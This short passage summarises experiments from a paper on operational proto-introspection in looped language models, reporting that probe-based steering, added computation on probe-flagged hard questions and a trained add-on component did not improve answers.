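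*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes several attempts to use such a signal inside the model, including steering along directions derived from probes, giving the model more computation on questions that the probe marked as hard, and training a small added component to respond to one of the directions. None improved the model's answers. That is only weak evidence that the model does not use the signal, because detecting a likely error does not supply the right answer.
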